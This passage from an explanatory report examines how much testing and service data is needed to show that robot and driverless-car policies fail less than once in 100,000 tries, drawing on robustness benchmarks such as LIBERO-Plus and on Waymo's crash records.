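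The approach needs less testing when physics rules out failure in most cases. The hospital robot can't strike a person who is nowhere near it. If close encounters, defined broadly enough to include people behind the robot, occur on at most one delivery in 100, testers only need to show that the robot strikes somebody in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. That takes 2,995 staged encounters without a strike, for instance with crash-test dummies. At a minute each, they would take 50 hours instead of 208 days. The result holds only if the dummies move as unpredictably as patients and visitors.

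## Checking whether test results carry over to new conditions

A test of 299,572 trials without a failure supports a claim only about the mix of situations testers drew the trials from. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 takes place in conditions the test left out, and the hospital robot strikes someone in half of those deliveries. It then strikes someone about once in 2,000 deliveries, even though the test's statistics were sound. Experiments with current robot models show that a 50% failure rate is realistic after a change such as a moved camera, although these experiments count unfinished tasks rather than injuries.

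### The share of unfamiliar situations

More trials, real or simulated, narrow the uncertainty about the average failure rate over the test distribution, but they don't add situations that the distribution lacks. Vincent and colleagues note that the "simulation" in their method can also be a physical robot that runs the policy repeatedly, so laboratory trials have to match deployment conditions too.

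Let ε be the share of deployment that is unlike anything in the tests, q the probability that the policy fails there, and p_known its failure rate everywhere else. The overall failure rate is

p = (1 − ε) · p_known + ε · q ≥ ε · q.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a classifier's accuracy in the same way. Suppose a policy never fails in familiar conditions but fails half the time in unfamiliar ones (q = 0.5). To succeed 99.999% of the time, it can meet unfamiliar conditions in at most 2 of every 100,000 tries (ε). Confirming that limit at 95% confidence takes about 150,000 representative samples from deployment, with no unfamiliar conditions in any of them.

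| Failure probability in unfamiliar situations (q) | Largest ε that five nines allows | Deployment samples needed, none unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 0.5 | 2 in 100,000 | 149,786 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Observers can collect these samples without running the policy, for instance by pushing a cart with cameras through the hospital. But someone has to judge whether the tests covered each recorded situation. The table also allows for no failures in familiar conditions. If the developer reserves half of the permitted failure rate for such failures, confirming ε takes about 300,000 samples when q is 0.5. The developer also needs about 600,000 failure-free trials in familiar conditions.

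A lower q helps a great deal, but q is hard to measure because testers cannot stage a situation that no one has thought of. They can only stage substitutes, such as a moved camera or an unusual object, and hope that the policy handles real surprises about as well.

### Bounding the difference between tests and deployment

Deployment can also contain familiar situations in different proportions, as when the hospital robot moves to a busier ward. The total variation distance covers this case as well as new situations. If P(s) is the probability of situation s in the tests and Q(s) its probability in deployment, then

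TV = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|.

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. As *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains, the distance also controls how far the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can move. The chance of failure in each situation is such a quantity, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in tests + TV.

The bound is very loose because it holds for every policy. Suppose the share of deliveries with a close encounter rises from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.01, so the bound on the failure rate is slightly above 1%. The true rate only doubles, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, but the bound must also cover a policy that fails in all of the additional encounters.

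For five nines, the distance has to be below 0.00001, which ordinary data cannot establish. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives an easy and a hard example of telling apart two distributions at a distance of δ. If an event never happens under one distribution and has probability δ under the other, about 1/δ samples are enough, or 100,000 for this target. Telling a fair coin from one biased by δ takes about 1/δ² samples, or 10 billion. Collecting that many at one delivery a minute would take 19,000 years.

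The hard example resembles ordinary changes in a robot's work. If half of all deliveries take place in the afternoon, an estimate of that share from 300,000 recorded deliveries has a standard error of 0.09 percentage points, about 90 times the whole allowance of 0.001 percentage points. Real situations also differ in far more than the time of day. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) reports that estimating the distance between two distributions over n kinds of situation to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of n/log n samples. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so engineers have to group them into kinds, and a coarse grouping can hide the difference that matters.

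Researchers can instead assume a limit on how much the new conditions differ from the original ones, and prove a bound on the failure rate that holds for any conditions within that limit. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) did this for a robot that avoids obstacles, then tested it among obstacles whose average radius was 11 cm larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the actual rate was about 91.8%. The guarantee held, but it allows a failure rate of 19.7%, nearly 20,000 times the one-in-100,000 limit, and it would not cover obstacles that differ from those in training by more than the assumed limit.

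Guarantees computed from samples are often loose for learned policies. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compared several training methods on two simulated tasks. The lowest upper bounds on the probability of a safety violation were 18% on one task and 15% on the other. Prashant and Easwaran list differences between training and deployment as one reason such bounds stay loose.

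### Estimating the chance of a new kind of situation

Observers can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. The Good-Turing estimate divides f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, by n, the number of observations:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose observers record 1,000 encounters in the hospital's corridors. Nurses walking past and visitors with flowers appear hundreds of times, while 22 kinds of encounter appear only once, including a child on a scooter and a patient who has slipped. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 22/1,000, or 2.2%. This works because each of those 22 encounters would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999, while none of the remaining 978 would have been.

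How quickly the chance of seeing a new kind falls depends on how many rare kinds there are and how rare they are. If there were only 100 kinds, all equally common, the expected chance would be about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 observations and below 2 in 100,000 after 1,100. Suppose instead that there is a long tail of kinds whose rarity grows with the square of their rank, so that the hundredth most common kind is 10,000 times rarer than the most common and the thousandth is a million times rarer. The expected chance after n observations is then about 0.69/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data reduces it only tenfold, from 2.2% after 1,000 observations to 0.22% after 100,000. Reaching 2 in 100,000 takes about 1.2 billion observations.

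The estimate also has a sampling error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error after n observations is about 0.61/n. With 300,000 observations, the typical error in that worst case is 0.14%, or about 70 times an ε of 2 in 100,000. The error is smaller for many distributions, but observers don't know in advance which distribution they have.

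Observers must also decide how finely to divide situations into kinds. If "person in corridor" is a single kind, later encounters with people in corridors never count as new, even if the policy mistakes people in white coats for walls. But if each posture and coat colour makes a separate kind, nearly every encounter is new. Pal and colleagues show this effect in motion-sensor recordings from two people. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer kinds, about 95% of the recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in a hospital database sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, but it held only 275 admissions, so few diagnoses could have appeared five times.

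The unit of observation matters for the same reason as in a failure test. The slipped patient may fill 200 consecutive camera frames, so a count by frame would record that kind of event 200 times instead of once. If every rare event lasts more than one frame, no kind is seen exactly once, and the estimated chance of something new is zero. Observers should count whole encounters instead of frames.

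### Ways in which deployment can differ

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes by whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the motion it should make. New lighting changes only the image, so the old motion would still work. A heavier cup or a slippery table may require a different motion without changing the camera image. A new object usually changes the image, the instruction and the motion.

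None of their 22 categories covers people who adapt to the robot. If the hospital's staff learn that the robot always stops and start cutting in front of it, the failure rate per delivery will rise with the number of close encounters, as it did on the busier ward. A larger test before deployment would not reveal this, because nobody behaves that way until the robot arrives.

A policy can also create unfamiliar situations through its own small mistakes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations. Those demonstrations mostly show situations a competent operator gets into. If the policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far, it may reach a position that no demonstration includes. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the demonstrations.

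Suppose a policy makes 600 decisions during a one-minute task, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the robot out of familiar situations. The policy makes an average of 0.0006 decisions per task in unfamiliar situations if it always recovers at once, and about 0.18, or 300 times as many, if it never recovers. The average grows in proportion to the number of decisions with immediate recovery, and to the square of that number with no recovery. Trials of complete tasks include this effect because the robot has to deal with the results of its own actions, but tests that only compare the policy's decisions with recorded demonstrations miss it.

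### Perturbation studies in simulation

Researchers can estimate q for particular changes by making those changes and counting how often the policy still completes its task. Much of this work uses LIBERO, the standard set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it was trained on, with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised motions.

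When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, the models OpenVLA and π0 failed every time. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes when the object was moved by up to about 0.4 units. In another trial, a model reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. With the bottle in place, it picked it up as usual even when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

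*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven types of change and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models completed. The last column is for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
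| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All altered tasks | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Some of these changes are large. The camera can move by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, which is more than an accidental knock would move it. But most of the benchmark scores cover one type of change at a time, and a deployed robot may well encounter dim light, a shifted camera and an unusual object on the same day. When Fei and colleagues combined two types of change, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

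Benchmark results from 2026 show better models, but performance still drops sharply in new conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model with 96.75% success on standard LIBERO completed 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks without extra training. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that its model, NEO-VLA, scored 94.5 for camera changes and 91.7 for changed instructions on LIBERO-Plus, with smaller gains for changes to the robot or the layout. In another simulator, *X2Real* (2026) found that all four models it tested did worse in unfamiliar conditions, with one falling from 53.9% to 34.3%.

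In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They ran 881,500 simulated episodes with faults such as a twisted camera mount, a miscalibrated arm, a slower control loop and worn gripper pads. The average success rate across eight models was 93.2% without faults, 91.4% at the mildest of five fault levels, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. A middle-level fault therefore lowered success by 16.5 percentage points. If an unfinished task counted as the declared failure, such faults could affect at most 6 tasks in 100,000 before the additional failures alone exceeded the limit of one in 100,000.

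A policy that passes a severe test may still fail a milder one. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of long household tasks, found that performance does not always fall steadily as a change in conditions gets stronger. In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models completed 79% to 97% of unaltered tasks and 40% to 63% of altered ones. Blur reduced one model's success rate gradually, but a distracting phrase in the instruction brought two models' success rates close to zero even at its mildest setting.

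These studies sometimes report different results for the same model. Cui and colleagues found that adding noise to the arm position OpenVLA-OFT receives had almost no effect, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, such noise cut every model's success by about half or more. The two benchmarks generate the noise differently and may use different versions of the model. A published robustness score therefore depends on the experimental setup as well as the policy.

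None of these benchmarks provides either number that a five-nines claim needs. The researchers choose how often each change appears, so the results can't be used to estimate ε. The benchmarks also measure q for unfinished tasks. The value of q could be much lower for striking a person, since a robot that misses a cup usually harms nobody, but a benchmark without people can't measure that.

### Results on real robots

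Experiments on hardware are smaller but show similar drops in success. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot succeeded in 80 of 90 trials with camera positions from its training and 48 of 90 with new ones. The drop varied greatly between tasks. With new camera positions, the robot closed a laptop in 26 of 30 trials but took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30. A training method that encourages the robot to take the same action from different viewpoints raised the total for new positions to 67 of 90.

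*World Pilot* (2026) compared four models on tasks such as folding towels and fitting a lid on a container, with 20 trials per setting. Changing the shape or position of the objects reduced the success rates of three models by 25 to 50 percentage points, and that of the paper's own model by no more than 20 points. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that, in real-world tests of a Gemini Robotics policy, extra objects on the table reduced performance the least, a new background reduced it more, and a new target object reduced it the most.

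Even 90 successes in 90 trials would leave an upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate in the new conditions.

### Broader training data

One response is to train on more varied data, so that fewer conditions are new to the policy. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested this approach in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted it to individual tasks, and compared it with policies that had each learned only one task. In simulation, the broadly trained model was significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed conditions.

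This is good evidence that broad data lowers q, although success still fell on most tasks when conditions changed. Broad training can also cause new failures. On one simulated task in normal conditions, the adapted model stood still in 89 of 200 runs. The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, which makes policies easy to compare but doesn't measure rare failures.

Gao and colleagues trained the same model on a larger collection of data from many robots. On a real arm, its average success rose from 22% to 48% in tests with changes that affect both the image and the required motion. New camera viewpoints, altered object shapes and references to several objects remained difficult. *RoboArena* (2025), which compares general-purpose policies on real robots, reports that one of their main strengths is coping with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, but concludes that much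 work remains before they are reliable.

ε depends on what the tests covered, so more training data lowers it only if the tests also become broader. In a webinar Frueh reported on, Thomas Dietterich recommended collecting data to cover the environment where the system will work, including its range of weather and lighting. That avoids the most obvious gaps, but when there is a long tail of rare conditions, each further tenfold reduction in ε takes a hundred times as much data.

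### Randomised simulation

In domain randomisation, the developer randomly varies properties such as friction, lighting and camera position during simulated training, hoping that the policy will then handle the real world as one more variation. Fei and colleagues' further training, which used such variety, raised success after camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. But it raised success from a changed starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

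Cui and colleagues tested whether robustness to one type of change carries over to another. They compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version given Fei and colleagues' further training. The extra training raised the success rate from 59% to 79% when the camera moved and from 70% to 87% when it turned. For faults that did not involve a camera, such as a miscalibrated arm, the two versions differed by at most two percentage points.

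Randomisation therefore lowers q for the properties that the developer varies. It can also lower ε if the tests vary those properties over the range that occurs in service. A property that nobody thought to vary stays unfamiliar. Sampling friction a billion times gives no data on what happens when a patient grabs the robot's arm. Even for camera changes, where the extra training worked best, the remaining failure rate of 7.2% is 7,200 times the five-nines limit.

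### Larger models

A larger model might respond sensibly to more situations that its robot data never included. Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differed mainly in the size of their language model, about 0.5 billion parameters in one and 7 billion in the other. After changes to the instruction, the average success rate was 18% with the smaller model and 35% with the larger one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), so it is only weak evidence that size lowers q.

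Newer models have proved more robust. In Cui and colleagues' tests, π0.5 averaged 84.6% across the hardware faults, compared with 75.2% for π0. After camera changes, NEO-VLA scored 94.5% and π0 scored 13.8%. These models also differ in design and training, so the comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from size. A larger model does not reduce ε. Its remaining failures may also be harder to find, because testers have fewer examples from which to work out what triggers them.

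### A narrower operational design domain

George Pappas observed at the same webinar that safety engineers usually restrict the conditions in which a system works, while machine-learning researchers try to make it work everywhere. Restricting the conditions can lower ε directly because it keeps the robot away from unfamiliar ones. Gao and colleagues note that understanding varied language matters less if a robot receives only a limited set of instructions. If a hospital robot accepts only 20 commands from a menu, testers can try all 20, and unfamiliar wording adds nothing to ε.

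Perturbation studies can help to set limits on operating conditions. The mildest faults in *LIBERO-RIG* include a camera turned by two degrees, so an operator could check the camera mount every morning and withdraw any robot whose camera has turned further. But the mildest faults still reduced average success by 1.8 percentage points, which is 1,800 times the allowed failure rate of one in 100,000. The operator would need tighter tolerances, a more robust policy or both. The operator also has to be able to enforce the limits, through physical barriers, inspections or software that detects unfamiliar conditions while the robot runs.

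A hospital cannot exclude patients and visitors, but it can restrict when the robot comes near them. If the robot can strike someone only in a close encounter, and these happen on one delivery in 100, then an ε of 2 in 100,000 deliveries allows one in 500 close encounters to be unfamiliar. Confirming that rate takes 1,497 representative encounters, none of them unfamiliar. But the tests must first cover enough kinds of behaviour, which takes about 120,000 encounters in the long-tailed example. If slower driving or a different route halves the number of close encounters per delivery, the limit rises to one in 250, and covering enough kinds of behaviour takes only about 30,000 encounters.

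## Learning from robots already in service

Driverless taxis offer the best evidence that counting outcomes can establish a very low failure rate. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At 95% confidence, that record puts their rate of serious-injury crashes below one per 35 million miles. But Waymo collected those miles on public roads, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were safe enough to release.

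### The distance a comparison with people takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

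Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer. If H is the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the cars, the distance is about

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 gives cars with the rate λ an 80% chance of passing. The formula gives 11 billion miles if the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, and about 1.1 billion if it is half the human rate.

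Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that self-driving cars are safe in terms of deaths. Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and they drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

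### Serious injuries and deaths

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%).

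Waymo has continued the count on its online safety hub. In March 2026, it reported 220.6 million miles and 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. The release covering the period to June reports 271.3 million miles and 95% fewer such crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies three where human drivers would have had 58. The March figures also imply three, so the latest 50.7 million miles added none, although cases still waiting for a police report could change that.

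Three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos, and none appears to have been the Waymo's fault, according to Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In January 2025, a collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed a person in San Francisco. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, fell into the road and died. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, after the hub's cut-off and outside its five cities. A car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

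The best human figure for comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in four areas where Waymo operates, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

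| Outcome | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 1 in 1.3 million miles |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1 in 35 million miles |
| Death | 2 | about 6 | 1 in 43 million miles |

Waymo's rate of serious injuries is clearly lower than the human benchmark, since even the upper bound is 87% below it. The result for deaths is unclear. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes in this distance about 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that the usual 95% standard allows. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically, and it does not report them separately.

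Leaving out the two deaths because the Waymo was not to blame would make the comparison unfair, since the human figure includes drivers who were not to blame either. Without those deaths, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's target.

Five nines per mile is a much weaker claim. Showing it takes 299,572 miles without a failure, which Waymo's fleet covers in about 13 hours. That failure rate would allow 2,700 serious-injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, nearly 50 times as many as human drivers would have had. At an assumed 25 miles per hour, the bound for serious injuries converts to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the unit used in the engineering standards. That is numerically within the band for performance level d and 700 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

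### The human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. Since about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo raises the human drivers' injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

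These adjustments raise the benchmark substantially. For San Francisco, the hub uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the weighting towards dense streets, although the years and boundaries also differ. Using its lower benchmark and its own selection of crashes, the IIHS study still found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with the hub's 90%.

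The serious-injury result is less sensitive to error in its benchmark, which has no correction for unreported crashes and would have to be about seven times too high before the difference stopped being significant. Across all four areas and about 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer with a nonfatal injury (68% to 89%).

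Some critics object to using the average driver as a standard. That average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars without automatic braking, so a new car with many sensors should do better whatever software drives it. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a useful baseline, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe".

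Empty cars also lower the injury count, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that somebody was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence for the overall reduction, but it doesn't give the injury rate per occupied mile.

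### Who reports the data

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, but most of its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those competitors' crash rates.

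Waymo also posts the identification number of every crash it counts, so anyone can check its selection against the federal files. But the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify them and found that, of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, at least 20 had descriptions that never mentioned it. These omissions make it harder for researchers to establish what happened, but they would not remove crashes from Waymo's airbag count, because a separate data field recorded the deployments.

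Jang's study compares types of crash instead of rates, so it can also include operators that publish no mileage. In more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the ratio is similar, at 14 to 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45. The comparison suggests that driverless cars rarely cause such collisions, but it cannot show how often they crash.

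According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of pooled data can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

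### Software that changes during the count

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software and more than one generation of hardware. Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability, notes that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes (Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strictly speaking, the record therefore describes an average over past versions rather than the version now on the road. Retraining creates the same problem for a robot policy.

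Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics, and that vehicle-safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology. It also assesses each new release separately before deployment. Driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers have. The fleet drives that far in 25 days. The same test for fatal crashes takes 136 million miles, or eight months. A month of fleet driving on one version can therefore be enough to show a lower rate of serious-injury crashes, but not of fatal ones.

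Cars that share software can also fail together. In one incident in November 2026, three Waymos entered the same closed construction zone. Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, so they would be too narrow if serious crashes also came in groups.

### New roads and new cities

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area (Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). The company paused freeway service, recalled its whole fleet for a software fix and resumed the service in July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department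 of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

This happened despite the good record on surface streets and the first software fix. The hub excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison, so the ban doesn't contradict the hub's figures. But it does show that those figures offer little support for a claim about a new kind of road.

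None of the closed-lane incidents injured anyone, so the problem would not have shown up in an injury count. Other near misses are also absent from the hub. In June 2026, CNN found hundreds of reports of robotaxis running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or coming within inches of pedestrians, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. Nobody can tell whether the number is high without a count of similar mistakes by human drivers, but an operator can still use such events as an early warning.

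The same question arises in new cities, where Waymo has driven fewer miles. The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none. Over the 21 million miles driven in Austin, that chance is about 3%.

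### Staged deployment

In a staged deployment, the operator starts with few robots, favourable conditions and close supervision, and expands only when the results of one stage justify the next. Waymo, for example, drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. It started in San Francisco with 70,000 miles in 2022.

Deploying robots in stages does not make a first failure less likely. Suppose the hospital robot has completed 3,000 deliveries without striking anyone, and the observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of reaching 300,000 deliveries without a strike is 3,000/300,000, or 1%. However the deliveries are divided into stages, the chances of completing each stage without a strike multiply to the same 1%.

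With a small fleet, fewer people get hurt before the operator can react. If the true rate is one strike in 10,000 deliveries and the operator needs a day to notice a problem and stop the fleet, ten robots each making one delivery a minute would strike one or two people that day, while a thousand would strike about 144.

Each stage therefore needs a limit on exposure, a list of events (including near misses) that stop the expansion, and a way to return to the previous stage. California's rules have worked this way since April 2026, when the state gained the power to restrict part of a driverless service. The state could close freeways to Waymo without stopping the company's half a million weekly trips on surface streets. Waymo may meanwhile test freeway driving with human safety drivers outside California, which amounts to going back a stage.

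The first stage has no service record, so something else must justify it, such as simulation, staged encounters with dummies or a supervisor with a stop button. If the supervisor stops the robot to prevent a collision, the operator must work out what the robot would have done alone and count a failure if it would probably have collided.

People near the robot bear much of the risk while this evidence accumulates, and most of them never agreed to take part. San Diego councilmember Marni Von Wilpert told the Los Angeles Times, "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming." Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, though sharing liability only helps pay for injuries and doesn't prevent them. They also recommend rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews.

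The usual argument for accepting this risk is that human drivers kill people too, so more people could die if we wait for near-perfect cars than if we release ones that are merely better than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that a crash by an immature system could provoke enough public anger to stop the industry. Teoh and colleagues give two examples of programmes that ended after one crash, Uber's after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and Cruise's after a car dragged one. The argument that early release saves lives is much weaker for many other robots. Hospital porters who carry medicines seldom hurt anyone, so most injuries caused by a delivery robot would be additional ones.

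### Manipulators and humanoids

Published service records for robot arms and humanoids are far shorter than Waymo's. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's mileage corresponds to about 10.9 million hours, roughly 170,000 times as long as the 64-hour runs by Figure and AgiBot.

That gap could close quickly. A thousand robots working around the clock would accumulate 10.9 million hours in 15 months. They would complete 299,572 one-minute tasks in about five hours, although those tasks would provide little evidence about injuries if hardly anyone came near the robots.

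Nobody has to publish such a record, so outside observers would struggle to use it. NHTSA's order covers vehicles on public roads, not humanoids in warehouses. US employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, but they don't have to report how many hours their robots ran. Those reports also cover only employees, so they would leave out a patient knocked over by a robot. To estimate a failure rate, a reporting scheme would have to collect robot hours, tasks, encounters with people and injuries, along with the software version for each.

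There is no common human benchmark either. Police reports and mileage estimates give a crash rate for drivers, but there is no official rate of porters striking patients per delivery. A hospital could measure this itself, but if the human rate is near one in 100,000, it would have to observe hundreds of thousands of deliveries. An absolute target such as five nines needs no human comparison, but somebody has to justify it.

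### What a driving record implies for one policy

Waymo's crash record reflects its whole service. The cars carry lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and can ask remote staff for information in unusual situations. The company restricts where they drive, and its safety assessment covers the vehicle's architecture and operations as well as its driving behaviour. The cars also have fallbacks. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, they treated intersections as four-way stops, and groups of them sat idle in the streets (Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*).

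A low crash rate for such a system does not show how reliable its learned parts are. Suppose a learned driving policy proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 miles, and engineered checks stop all but one in 1,000 of them. The fleet then has one crash in 10 million miles. A policy with no checks that made a dangerous mistake once in 10 million miles would have the same crash rate. If a developer copied the first policy into a robot without the checks, the robot's failure rate would be 1,000 times the fleet's crash rate.

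The driving record therefore shows that counting can demonstrate a failure rate below one in 100,000, at least for miles driven by a fleet already in service. But it is weak evidence about a single vision-language-action model that sends its outputs straight to a robot's motors. A developer could make the comparison more informative by logging every time a safeguard overrides the policy and publishing that rate next to the injury rate.

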